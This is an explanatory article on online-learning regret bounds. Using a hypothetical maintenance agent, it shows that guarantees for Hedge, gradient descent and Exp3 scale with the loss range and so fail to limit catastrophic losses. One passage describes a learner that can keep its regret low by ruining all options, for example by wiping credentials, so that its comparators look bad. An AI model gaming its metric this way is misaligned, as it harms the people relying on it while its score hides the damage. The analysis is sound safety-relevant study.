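# How regret bounds depend on the loss range, and what they say about catastrophic losses

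## What does a regret bound promise?

Online learning is machine learning in which an algorithm makes decisions one after another and adjusts as the results come in. The more familiar statistical approach first trains a model on data, then tests how well it does. In online learning, training and testing happen together, so every decision counts towards the score, including the early ones the algorithm makes before it has learned anything. The standard guarantee is a regret bound, which limits how much more the algorithm loses over a whole run than it would have lost by taking the single best action every time.

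Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed judging an action by the gap between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games in 1957, and computer scientists have since applied it to tasks like filtering spam, choosing advertisements and routing network traffic.

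### The repeated game

A learner faces the same N actions in each of T rounds. Suppose the learner is a software agent that does maintenance jobs for a company and picks one of N = 10 procedures for each job. A routine error costs the company between 0 and 1 dollars. The worst error, a catastrophe such as deleting a customer database that has no backup, costs M = 1,000,000 dollars.

Each round has four steps:

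1. The learner chooses an action, possibly at random.
2. The environment assigns a loss to every action, without seeing the choice that the learner has just made.
3. The learner suffers the loss of the action it chose.
4. The learner receives feedback, which it can use in later rounds.

Regret bounds depend heavily on the feedback the learner gets. Under full information, the learner sees what every action would have lost. In *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1995) illustrate this with a gambler who divides a fixed stake among several friends to bet on races for him. After each race, he sees how every friend did and can divide the next stake accordingly. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because a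 player who puts a coin in one machine doesn't learn what the others would have paid.

The maintenance agent will usually be in the slot-machine player's position, since nobody runs the other nine procedures to see what would have happened. It therefore has to try procedures to learn about them, and trying them can cause large losses. With bandit feedback, it can observe that a procedure deletes the database only by running that procedure, whereas full information would show it that loss even in a round when it had chosen another.

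The environment may set the losses in any way, as long as they stay within the given range. The literature calls whatever sets the losses the adversary, even when it isn't hostile. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a rigged casino whose owner sets the payout of every machine at every step, perhaps maliciously. A gambler there can still be sure of doing almost as well as the best single machine.

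### Measuring regret

Write $\ell_t(i)$ for the loss of action i in round t, and $a_t$ for the action that the learner takes. The regret after T rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) - \min_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i).$$

The first sum is the learner's total loss. The second is the total loss of the comparator, the single action that would have lost the least if played in every round.

| Round | Loss of action A | Loss of action B | Learner takes | Learner loses |
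|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | B | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | A | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | A | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.7 | | 1.6 |

Action A has the smaller total loss, so it is the comparator, and the regret is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, or about 0.13 per round. Under bandit feedback, the learner observes only its own losses of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1. It cannot compute its regret because it never observes the loss of the action it didn't choose. Orabona recounts that Savage disliked the word "regret" for much the same reason, because he thought it might suggest that the loss necessarily becomes known.

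The comparator is a modest standard. Taking A, then B, then A would have lost only 0.6, half of what the comparator lost, and a learner that happened to do that would have a regret of −0.6. No learner can match the best sequence in general, though. In each round, an adversary that knows the algorithm can give a loss of 0 to whichever of ten actions the learner is least likely to take, and a loss of 1 to the other nine. The best sequence then loses nothing, while the learner loses at least 0.9 per round on average, however long it plays. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) proves bounds against changing sequences, but these loosen as the number of switches between actions grows. Most of the theory uses a single fixed action as the comparator.

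### Why sublinear regret is worth having

Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that $R_T / T$ shrinks towards zero (or below it) as $T$ increases. If regret equals $\sqrt{T}$, for example, it is 10 after 100 rounds and 1,000 after a million, but the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.001. If regret were instead a tenth of $T$, the learner's average loss would always be 0.1 higher than the comparator's. Researchers call an algorithm with sublinear regret a "no-regret" algorithm. The name is a little misleading because total regret may still grow without limit, which matters to anyone who needs to cap total harm.

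One of Orabona's examples shows how such a guarantee can hold without any forecast. In each round, an adversary picks a secret number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the learner's loss is the squared difference. The learner always guesses the average of the numbers so far. Orabona proves that its regret, measured against the best fixed guess, is at most 4 + 4 ln T for every possible sequence, even if later numbers don't resemble earlier ones. That comes to about 32 after a thousand rounds and about 59 after a million, when the average per round is below 0.0001. The bound grows slowly because the best fixed guess in hindsight is the average of the whole sequence, and after many rounds one more number changes that average only slightly. The learner's guess, which is the average through the previous round, therefore stays close to the average that includes the current number.

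Regret bounds are attractive mainly because they hold however the data arise. A statistical guarantee typically assumes something about the data, such as independent draws from a fixed distribution. Auer and colleagues give the example of choosing a route for packets through a communication network, where the loss on each route shifts in ways that no fixed distribution is likely to describe, and where it may be impossible to know which assumptions would be right. The maintenance agent has the same difficulty, because failure rates measured last month are little help in predicting how a procedure will perform after a software update. A worst-case bound holds for every sequence of losses within the stated range, so it still holds after the update. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) allow the mechanism behind the outcomes to be deterministic, random, or even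 hostile and responsive to the learner's own behaviour.

### A catastrophe that strikes every action

However, a regret bound limits the learner's loss only relative to the comparator's. Adding the same amount to every action's loss in a round raises both totals equally, so the regret does not change. If a catastrophe in round 2 of the example above had added a million to each action's loss, the learner would have lost 1,000,001.6 and the comparator 1,000,001.2, and the regret would still be 0.4. Similarly, if even the best of the agent's ten procedures deletes the database three times in a run, an agent with zero regret has cost the company at least three million dollars. A regret bound is informative about safety only to the extent that some fixed action is safe.

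That may seem fair when the disaster was unavoidable, but it is harder to accept when the learner caused it. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an example. If the learner's first action is y, every action loses 1 in every later round; otherwise every action loses 0. A learner that starts with y loses almost T, yet its regret is zero, because the formula takes the history as it happened and changes only the current action, and by then all the actions are equally bad. Suppose the maintenance agent wipes the company's access credentials on its first job, so that all ten procedures fail from then on. Its later failures add nothing to its regret. The paper points out that an algorithm could achieve low regret by learning to make the actions it is compared with look bad.

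Arora and colleagues propose policy regret as a remedy. It compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost had it played the comparator from the first round, with the environment reacting to that different history. This is closer to what most people would take "regret" to mean. However, they prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an environment that may react to anything in the past, because a single bad first move can ruin the run. A weaker guarantee is possible if the environment reacts only to a fixed number of recent rounds. With a finite set of actions and bandit feedback, a learner that repeats each choice over a batch of rounds can then keep its policy regret to the order of $T^{2/3}$. This guarantee does not cover an irreversible catastrophe, because its effects last beyond any fixed number of rounds.

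### Expected losses and actual ones

Learners in this setting usually have to randomise. Suppose there are two actions and the learner follows a deterministic rule. An adversary that knows the rule can predict each choice and give it a loss of 1 and the other action a loss of 0. Over T rounds the learner loses T, while the better of the two fixed actions loses at most T/2, so regret is at least T/2, which is not sublinear. The learner can avoid this by drawing each action from a probability distribution, because the adversary may know the distribution but cannot predict which action will be drawn.

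Bounds for such learners usually concern the expected loss, the average over the learner's own random draws. Freund and Schapire's gambler actually loses an average, because the stake is divided among ten friends and the gambler bears the weighted average of their losses. The maintenance agent must choose one procedure each round. Suppose that in some round it gives a probability of one in a million to a procedure that would delete the database, a million-dollar loss, and that the other nine would cost nothing. Its expected loss is one dollar, the same as for a certain one-dollar error. After a thousand such rounds the expected total is a thousand dollars, but there is about a 99.9% chance that the company has lost nothing, and otherwise it has lost a million dollars or more.

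Regret can also be averaged in several ways. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi distinguish the expected regret, which compares the learner with the action that did best on the losses that actually occurred, from the weaker pseudo-regret, which compares it with the action that is best in expectation. The two can differ when catastrophes are rare. Suppose two procedures normally cost nothing, but each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a million-dollar loss. Their expected losses are equal, so the pseudo-regret is zero whichever one the learner uses. The expected regret for a single round is about one dollar, because the learner's procedure may fail when the other would not have.

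Some bounds cover the actual loss, with a stated probability of failure. For losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the actual total exceeds the expected total by more than $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(1/\delta)}$ with a probability of at most δ. Over 10,000 rounds, with δ = 1%, that margin is about 152 units, or 0.015 per round. The margin per round is small, but one unit is the largest loss possible in a single round.

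### What the unit scale hides

A worst-case bound requires some limit on the losses. Hazan (2019) explains in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* that with unlimited losses, an adversary could make the first loss enormous and keep shrinking the scale afterwards, so that the algorithm never recovers from its first step. Textbooks and papers therefore fix a range, usually 0 to 1. Freund and Schapire adopt this range "without loss of generality", since any bounded loss can be rescaled to fit. Auer and colleagues call the extension to other ranges straightforward. For losses between 0 and a known M, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi divide the losses by M and run the same algorithm.

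This rescaling is valid algebra, but it removes the loss range, the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss in one round, from the formulas, and we have to multiply by it again to get an answer in dollars. For the maintenance agent, dividing by M turns the database deletion into a loss of 1 and a full one-dollar error into a loss of 0.000001. An average regret of 0.01 per round, which looks good on that scale, allows an excess loss of 10,000 dollars per round, ten thousand times the largest routine loss. The allowance of 152 units for bad luck becomes 152 million dollars, the cost of 152 deleted databases. The standard regret bounds likewise grow in proportion to the loss range.

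## Why are the standard bounds proportional to the loss range?

Bad luck or an adversary can mislead a learner that reacts strongly to every loss, while a learner that reacts weakly is slow to abandon a bad action. The learning rate, written η, sets the strength of the reaction, and the standard bounds come from balancing these two costs. Reacting slowly costs an amount proportional to 1/η. Overreacting costs an amount proportional to ηM² per round, because a loss of size M shifts the learner's choice in proportion to ηM, and a mistaken shift can itself cost up to M. For positive constants A and B, the sum

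$$\frac{A}{\eta} + B\eta M^2$$

is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{A/B}/M$, where it equals $2M\sqrt{AB}$. The squared range thus becomes a single factor of M. Since B grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the bound takes the form $M\sqrt{T}$. Hedge, online gradient descent and Exp3, the standard algorithms for three versions of the problem, all follow this pattern.

### Hedge

Hedge is the algorithm that Freund and Schapire devised for their gambler, and it needs full information. Every action starts with a weight of 1. After each round, Hedge shrinks the weight of every action according to its loss, and it draws its next action with probabilities proportional to the weights:

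$$w_{t+1}(i) = w_t(i)\, e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)}, \qquad p_t(i) = \frac{w_t(i)}{W_t}, \qquad W_t = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_t(j).$$

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a regret bound by finding upper and lower limits on the logarithm of the total weight. They assume losses between 0 and 1, but the same steps work for losses between 0 and M.

The lower limit comes from the comparator. If its total loss is $L^*$, its final weight is $e^{-\eta L^*}$, and the total weight cannot be smaller than that. The total starts at N, so

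$$\ln \frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1} \geq -\eta L^* - \ln N.$$

The loss range plays no part here. It enters through the upper limit. In round t, the total weight shrinks by the factor $\sum_i p_t(i) e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)}$, which is the average of $e^{-\eta X}$ when X is the loss of the randomly drawn action. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality in probability theory, limits averages of this kind. For any random quantity X between a and b, and any number s,

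$$\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{sX}\right] \leq s\,\mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{s^2 (b-a)^2}{8}.$$

Setting s = −η and b − a = M, and writing $\bar\ell_t$ for the learner's expected loss in round t, we get

$$\ln \frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} \leq -\eta \bar\ell_t + \frac{\eta^2 M^2}{8}.$$

The range appears only in this line of the proof. It is squared because the last term allows for the variance of the loss, and a quantity between 0 and M can have a variance of up to M²/4. The variance reaches that maximum when the quantity is 0 or M with equal probability, so the worst round for Hedge is one in which Hedge puts half its probability on actions that cause a catastrophe and half on actions that have zero loss.

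Adding up the T rounds, combining the two limits and dividing by η gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\ell_t - L^* \leq \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T M^2}{8}.$$

The two terms are equal when $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}\,/M$, and the bound is then

$$M\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

This learning rate requires knowing T in advance. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that when T is unknown, the learner can decrease η over the rounds instead, which roughly doubles the bound.

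For the maintenance agent with ten procedures and 10,000 rounds, the guarantee is about 107M, or 107 million dollars. The tuned learning rate is about 0.00000004, so the agent responds very little to losses. If a procedure deletes the database, its weight falls by about 4%. If all procedures started with equal weights, the probability that the agent picks that one again drops only from 10% to 9.6%. Even 10,000 dollars' worth of routine errors, the most that one procedure can accumulate in the whole run, would reduce its weight by only 0.04%.

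At the faster learning rate suited to losses between 0 and 1, about 0.043, a single catastrophe would multiply a procedure's weight by $e^{-42{,}900}$, and the agent would in practice avoid that procedure until the others had done as badly. This is sensible if the catastrophe reveals a lasting defect, but a worst-case bound also has to cover sequences in which it does not.

Suppose one catastrophe happens in every round, always to one of the procedures that have had the fewest so far, and all other losses are zero. Each procedure then has exactly one catastrophe in every cycle of ten rounds. The fast learner picks at random among the procedures with the fewest, so its chance of a catastrophe is 1/10 in the first round of a cycle, 1/9 in the second, and so on, reaching 1 in the tenth. It has 2.93 catastrophes per cycle on average, compared with one for any fixed procedure. Over 10,000 rounds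 its regret is about 1,929M, eighteen times the upper bound guaranteed for the slow learner.

### Online gradient descent

Hedge picks from a list, but many decisions are numbers, such as how many hours to leave between backups. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced an algorithm for such decisions. One example is a factory that must choose what to produce before it learns what the goods are worth. In each round the learner picks a point $x_t$ from a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The loss is a convex function of the point, so its graph lies on or above each of its tangents.

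After each round, the learner computes the gradient $g_t$, which gives the direction and steepness of the loss's fastest increase at $x_t$. It then steps the opposite way:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t - \eta g_t\right).$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the set with the nearest point inside it.

The step has to be small, because jumping to whatever would have worked best so far can fail badly. Orabona gives an example in which the learner picks x between −1 and 1 and the loss is a slope times x, with slopes of −0.5, 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. A learner that always picks the point with the lowest total past loss jumps between 1 and −1 and loses 1 in every round after the first, while always picking 0 would have lost nothing.

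To prove a regret bound for gradient descent, Orabona follows the squared distance between $x_t$ and an arbitrary comparator u in the set. Projection never moves a point further from u, so expanding the square gives

$$\|x_{t+1} - u\|^2 \leq \|x_t - u\|^2 - 2\eta \langle g_t, x_t - u\rangle + \eta^2 \|g_t\|^2.$$

Convexity guarantees that $\ell_t(x_t) - \ell_t(u) \leq \langle g_t, x_t - u\rangle$, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Rearranging, we get

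$$\ell_t(x_t) - \ell_t(u) \leq \frac{\|x_t - u\|^2 - \|x_{t+1} - u\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\|g_t\|^2.$$

In other words, whenever the learner loses much more than u does, its next step brings it closer to u, apart from an error that depends on the length of the step. When we add up the rounds, each intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. Let D be the diameter of the set, the largest distance between two of its points, and let G be the largest length of any gradient. Then

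$$R_T \leq \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta T G^2}{2},$$

and choosing $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$ gives the bound $DG\sqrt{T}$.

The size of the losses enters the bound when G² replaces $\|g_t\|^2$. A gradient measures how much the loss changes per unit of movement, so stating losses in cents instead of dollars makes every gradient 100 times as long. Multiplying the losses by M multiplies G by M. The step size η must change too, as can be seen by checking units, which Orabona recommends. For $\eta g_t$ to be a distance, η must have units of squared distance divided by loss, so it has to shrink when the losses grow. Switching from dollars to cents without changing η would make every step 100 times too long.

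The loss range is at most DG, but DG can be far larger than the range when the loss rises steeply over a small part of the set. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is zero up to x = 0.99 and then rises linearly to M at x = 1. The range is M and the diameter is 1, but the slope is 100M. The bound is then $100M\sqrt{T}$, which for T below 10,000 is larger than MT, the most that any learner could lose. The gradient bound can therefore be much weaker than the loss range suggests when a catastrophe lies just past a threshold.

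Online gradient descent also applies to the ten procedures if we treat the agent's list of ten probabilities as a point. The expected loss is then a linear function of that point, and its gradient is the list of the ten losses. The set of possible points has diameter $\sqrt{2}$ and G is at most $M\sqrt{N}$, so the bound is $M\sqrt{2NT}$. This is weaker than Hedge's bound, which grows with N only as $\sqrt{\ln N}$.

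### Exp3

Hedge's update needs the loss of every action, so it does not work with bandit feedback. Exp3 ("exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation") replaces the missing losses with estimates. Auer and colleagues describe it in terms of rewards between 0 and 1, so a loss of ℓ becomes a reward of 1 − ℓ/M. A round with no loss gives a reward of 1, and a catastrophe, with loss M, gives a reward of 0.

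The estimates rely on importance weighting. If Exp3 takes action $i$, which had probability $p_t(i)$, and earns the reward $x_t(i)$, it records the estimate $\hat{x}_t(i) = x_t(i)/p_t(i)$ for that action and 0 for every other action. Suppose an action has a probability of 4% and would earn 0.5. Exp3 then records 12.5 in 4% of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.5. The estimate is correct on average but far off in any single round.

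Exp3 multiplies each weight by $\exp(\gamma \hat{x}_t(i)/N)$, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, and it chooses actions with probabilities

$$p_t(i) = (1-\gamma)\frac{w_t(i)}{W_t} + \frac{\gamma}{N}.$$

The added γ/N makes Exp3 keep trying every action. It also prevents any estimate from exceeding N/γ, so the exponent in the weight update is at most 1. Auer and colleagues can therefore use the inequality $e^z \leq 1 + z + (e-2)z^2$, valid for z ≤ 1, where the proof for Hedge uses Hoeffding's lemma. The squared term once more measures the cost of overreacting. Its average size depends on

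$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_t(i)\, \hat{x}_t(i)^2\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_t(i)^2 \leq N.$$

With full information, the corresponding sum would be $\sum_i p_t(i)\, x_t(i)^2$, which is at most 1. Dividing by small probabilities makes the estimates noisy, and the noise costs up to a factor of N inside the square root. The rest of the proof follows the total weight as before and gives an expected regret of at most $(e-1)\gamma T + (N \ln N)/\gamma$. The best γ turns this into $2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{TN\ln N}$. In dollars the squared term carries a factor of M², and the bound carries a factor of M:

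$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \leq 2.63\, M \sqrt{T N \ln N}.$$

The constant 2.63 is specific to this 2002 version of the algorithm. For the maintenance agent over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,262M, almost twelve times Hedge's bound.

Part of that allowance covers deliberate experiments. The best γ in this example is about 0.037, so Exp3 gives each procedure a probability of at least 0.37% in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. If one procedure deleted the database every time, Exp3 would still run it about 37 times on average, at a cost of 37 million dollars, which is well within the guarantee.

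The guarantee also covers only the average regret over Exp3's random draws. Auer and colleagues warn that the estimates vary so much that the actual regret might reach the order of $T^{3/4}$. They therefore designed a variant, Exp3.P, that adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate. With a failure probability of 1%, its bound for the maintenance agent is about 7,700M, compared with a total loss of 10,000M if the agent lost the database in every round.

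### Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the factor?

A better algorithm might improve the constants or the dependence on N, but not the dependence on M. Let $V_M$ be the smallest worst-case expected regret that any learner can guarantee over T rounds when the losses may be anything between 0 and M. Then

$$V_M = M\, V_1.$$

Rescaling the losses proves half of this, that $V_M$ is at most $M V_1$. Dividing by M matches each sequence of losses on the large scale with exactly one on the small scale. A learner designed for the small scale can be given the divided losses, so it makes the same choices on both sequences, and its regret on the large scale is M times its regret on the small scale.

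The conversion also works in reverse. Suppose an algorithm guaranteed a regret of at most half of $M V_1$ for losses up to M. We could take a problem with losses between 0 and 1, multiply every loss by M and run the algorithm. On the original scale, its regret would be at most half of $V_1$. But $V_1$ is by definition the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee on that scale, so no such algorithm exists.

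The argument holds however the learner works, with either full information or bandit feedback, but it assumes that the adversary may use the whole range. The maintenance agent's losses have a gap between a one-dollar error and a million-dollar catastrophe. This makes no real difference, because the standard sequences that force high regret use only the two extreme values, 0 and M.

With full information, coin tosses show that every learner has regret proportional to M on some loss sequence. Suppose every action loses either 0 or M in every round, depending on its own toss of a fair coin. Past tosses don't help predict the next one, so any learner's expected loss is M/2 per round. The comparator does better because it is the action with the smallest total loss. Each action's total loss has a standard deviation of $M\sqrt{T}/2$, and when N is large, the smallest of N such totals is typically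 about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations below the mean. Multiplying these gives $M\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$, which is Hedge's bound. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi accordingly state that the bound cannot be improved. With only ten actions, the smallest total is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so over 10,000 rounds the regret averages about 77M, and at least one sequence must produce a regret at least as high as the average.

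The same reasoning applies to gradient descent. Let x lie in an interval of length D centred on zero, and let each loss be Gx or −Gx with equal probability. Any x chosen before the loss is revealed has an expected loss of zero, while the endpoint that turns out better has an expected total loss of about $-0.4\,DG\sqrt{T}$ over T rounds. Hazan uses a many-dimensional version to show that every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order $DG\sqrt{T}$, even if the losses come from a fixed distribution.

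| Ten actions, 10,000 rounds | Routine losses only (M = 1) | With catastrophes (M = 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge, guarantee | 107 dollars | 107 million dollars |
| Online gradient descent on the probabilities, guarantee | 447 dollars | 447 million dollars |
| Exp3, guarantee | 1,262 dollars | 1,262 million dollars |
| Least that any algorithm can guarantee | about 77 dollars or more | about 77 million dollars or more |

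Bandit feedback makes the problem even harder as the number of actions grows. Auer and colleagues prove that for losses between 0 and 1, every algorithm has a worst-case expected regret of at least $\frac{1}{20}\min(\sqrt{NT},\, T)$. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Gerchinovitz and Lattimore, 2016) gives a similar argument. In one case, an action unknown to the learner causes a catastrophe in half of all rounds, and the other actions do so slightly more often. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the difference is 0.8 percentage points. Telling 50% from 50.8% with any confidence takes thousands of trials of each action, but the learner has an average of only 1,000 rounds per action. The resulting regret is at least $M\sqrt{TN}/16$.

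In the maintenance example, the bandit limit is only 20M. The coin-toss limit of 77M is stronger, and it also applies to bandit learners, since a learner with full information could ignore what it sees about the other actions. The bandit limit becomes stronger once there are several hundred actions, because √N grows much faster than √(ln N).

Ignoring constants, Exp3's upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln N}$. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore credit Audibert and Bubeck with an algorithm that removes this factor when the adversary fixes the losses in advance. This improves the dependence on N, but the bound is still proportional to M. An assumption that excludes the hard sequences, in which catastrophes occur about half the time, can allow a smaller bound. For example, bounds that depend on the observed losses are smaller when catastrophes are rare.

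### The spread within a round

The loss range is the difference between the largest and smallest losses across all rounds and actions. The narrower effective range is the largest difference between two actions' losses in the same round. The two differ when a catastrophe raises every action's loss in the same round. Suppose a data centre fails in some rounds and costs the company a million dollars on top of any routine loss, whichever procedure the agent has chosen. In those rounds, all ten losses lie between 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 dollars. If nothing else goes wrong, the loss range is about a million dollars and the effective range is 1 dollar.

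With full information, Hedge can take advantage of this. Adding the same loss to every action multiplies every weight by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Hoeffding's lemma also depends only on the width of the interval that contains the round's losses. If we tune the learning rate to an effective range of ρ, the bound becomes $\rho\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$. In the data centre example, this lowers the bound from 107 million dollars to 107 dollars. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore describe an algorithm by Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz that adapts to ρ without knowing it in advance, with an expected regret of at most $2\rho\sqrt{T\ln N} + 4\rho\ln N + 6\rho$.

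This refinement removes only those catastrophes that the agent could not have avoided by choosing differently. If one procedure deletes the database in a round when another does not, the effective range is about M again. Thune and Seldin (2018), in *Adaptation to Easy Data in Prediction with Limited Advice*, prove that regret must then grow in proportion to the effective range. For any learner that observes two losses per round, its own and that of one other action, some loss sequence with an effective range of at most ρ makes the expected regret at least $0.02\,\rho\sqrt{NT}$, provided T is at least 3N/32. An ordinary bandit learner observes only its own loss, so the bound applies to it too.

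Bandit learners cannot in general benefit from a small effective range. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore prove that for losses between 0 and M, every bandit algorithm has an expected regret of at least $M\sqrt{T(N-1)}/504$ on some sequence of losses, even if the actions' losses must stay within $0.22M\sqrt{(N-1)/T}$ of one another in every round. The result requires T to be at least about 84(N − 1). With ten procedures, a million rounds and M = 1,000,000 dollars, the losses in each round are within 660 dollars of one another, yet the bandit learner's expected regret on some sequence is at least 5.9 million dollars. A version of Hedge tuned to that spread would guarantee a regret below 0.71 million dollars.

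In this construction, each round adds the same large random loss to every action, and the actions otherwise differ only slightly. A learner with full information sees the loss of every action, so the shared loss cancels out when it compares them. A bandit learner sees only the loss of the action it chose. If it loses 600,000 dollars with one procedure today and 300,000 with another tomorrow, it cannot tell whether the second procedure is better or the shared loss was smaller on the second day. The same construction shows that a bandit learner's regret can be just as high even when one action is the best in every round, a situation in which a learner with full information can keep its regret from growing with T.

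One extra observation per round removes the obstacle. Thune and Seldin's algorithm, SODA, chooses an action, then picks another at random and observes its loss without incurring it. It learns from the difference between the two losses, in which the loss they share cancels. The main term of its regret bound has order $\rho\sqrt{TN\ln N}$. For the maintenance agent, the extra observation could be a trial run of a second procedure on a copy of the database.

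The guarantee still depends on the full range, though. For $N$ procedures with losses between 0 and $M$, the theorem's bound includes a fixed term of $4M(N-1)\ln N$. With ten procedures and $M$ equal to one million dollars, this term is about 83 million dollars, however small the differences between the procedures.

### Curved losses

Some problems escape the √T. In the guessing game with squared losses, regret grows only with the logarithm of T, and Hazan shows that this is true of curved losses in general. A loss function is α-strongly convex if it rises above each of its tangents by at least α/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. For such losses, online gradient descent with the shrinking step size $\eta_t = 1/(\alpha t)$ satisfies

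$$R_T \leq \frac{G^2}{2\alpha}\,(1 + \ln T).$$

The proof follows the distance to the comparator, as before. The step size now changes from round to round, so the distances no longer fully cancel. Each round leaves $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|x_t - u\|^2$, because $1/\eta_t$ grows by α per round. The extra term from curvature, $-\frac{\alpha}{2}\|x_t - u\|^2$, cancels this exactly. The remaining term is $\frac{G^2}{2}\sum_t \eta_t$. The steps shrink like 1/t, so their sum grows like ln T, but the factor of G² remains.

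Suppose the numbers in the guessing game lie between 0 and B, and the losses are in dollars. The largest possible loss is B², the steepest slope is 2B, and α = 2. Hazan's bound becomes

$$R_T \leq B^2(1 + \ln T),$$

which is the loss range times a logarithm. With B = 1,000 the range is a million dollars, and over 10,000 rounds the bound is 10.2 million. The ordinary gradient descent bound, $DG\sqrt{T} = 2B^2\sqrt{T}$, would be 200 million. Curvature makes the guarantee about twenty times tighter, but in both cases doubling the range doubles the bound. The general formula has the same property: multiplying all losses by M multiplies G² by M² and α by M, so their ratio grows by a factor of M.

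Curvature cannot help the maintenance agent choose among its ten procedures, because its expected loss is linear in the probabilities it assigns to them. The coin-toss argument applies to linear losses and rules out any worst-case guarantee below the order of $M\sqrt{T}$. Curvature could help the agent in a side task, such as estimating how much disk space a job will need, if the loss from a wrong estimate grows with the square of the error.

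## How many rounds until one catastrophe is averaged away?

However large M is, Hedge's average regret per round has a limit of at most zero as the run gets longer. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call this property Hannan consistency, after James Hannan, and show that Hedge has it with probability 1 if its learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. But the limit doesn't determine how many rounds it takes for the average to become small. A company could run a Hannan-consistent agent for centuries and still lose more per job than it can afford. To calculate the number of rounds, we have to go back to the bound for a finite run, $M\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$, and decide what we want it to establish.

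### Three tests of the bound

| What the bound should establish | Condition | Ten actions, M = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total regret is below the trivial limit, MT | $T > (\ln N)/2$ | From the second round |
| Average regret is at most ε per round | $T \geq M^2 \ln N/(2\varepsilon^2)$ | After 1.15 trillion rounds, for ε = 1 |
| Total regret is below the cost of one catastrophe, M | $T < 2/\ln N$ | Never |

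Regret cannot exceed MT, the regret of a learner that has a catastrophe in every round while the comparator loses nothing. Hedge's bound falls below this limit almost at once, and how soon it does so doesn't depend on M, because M multiplies both the bound and the limit. For the maintenance agent with its ten procedures, the bound allows 1.5 excess catastrophes in two rounds, 10.7 in a hundred and 107 in ten thousand. The bound is therefore informative early on, since it limits excess catastrophes to about 11% of rounds after a hundred rounds and 1% after ten thousand.

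For a million-dollar catastrophe, 1% is far too many. It amounts to an average regret of about 10,000 dollars per job. If the company can tolerate an average of ε dollars, it needs

$$M\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}} \leq \varepsilon, \qquad \text{or} \qquad T \geq \frac{M^2 \ln N}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of rounds required. M does not cancel because the tolerance is set on the scale of routine losses, while the regret may consist of catastrophes. A tolerance of one dollar per job allows one excess catastrophe per million jobs, and the share of jobs that the bound allows to be excess catastrophes shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

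Neither condition limits the total. The bound can rule out even one excess catastrophe only if it is below M, which requires T to be less than 2/ln N. With two actions, a run of one or two rounds is short enough. With three to seven actions, only a single round is, and with eight or more, no run is. Because the bound concerns the expected loss, meeting this requirement would only keep the average number of excess catastrophes below about one, which is far from making a catastrophe unlikely.

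A better algorithm would not help much. Suppose that in the first round the adversary makes every procedure delete the database except the three that the agent is least likely to choose. The agent then has at least a 70% chance of a catastrophe. In the second round, the adversary spares only the one of those three that the agent is now least likely to choose, so the chance of a catastrophe is at least two thirds. That procedure has caused no loss in either round, so the agent's expected regret is at least 1.37M. With ten actions, then, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below M for more than one round.

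The regret bound stays at or below K excess catastrophes for $2K^2/\ln N$ rounds, so a company that could survive 100 of them would have a guarantee for about 8,700 rounds. After that, the bound exceeds what the company can survive and keeps growing.

Could one run satisfy both the company's tolerance for average regret and its limit of one excess catastrophe? It would have to be longer than $M^2\ln N/(2\varepsilon^2)$ and shorter than $2/\ln N$, which is possible only if

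$$M < \frac{2\varepsilon}{\ln N}.$$

With ten actions and a tolerance of one dollar, the worst possible loss would have to be below 87 cents, which is less than a full routine error. With two actions, the limit would be 2.89 dollars. For any catastrophic loss, the bound on total regret exceeds M long before the bound on average regret becomes acceptable.

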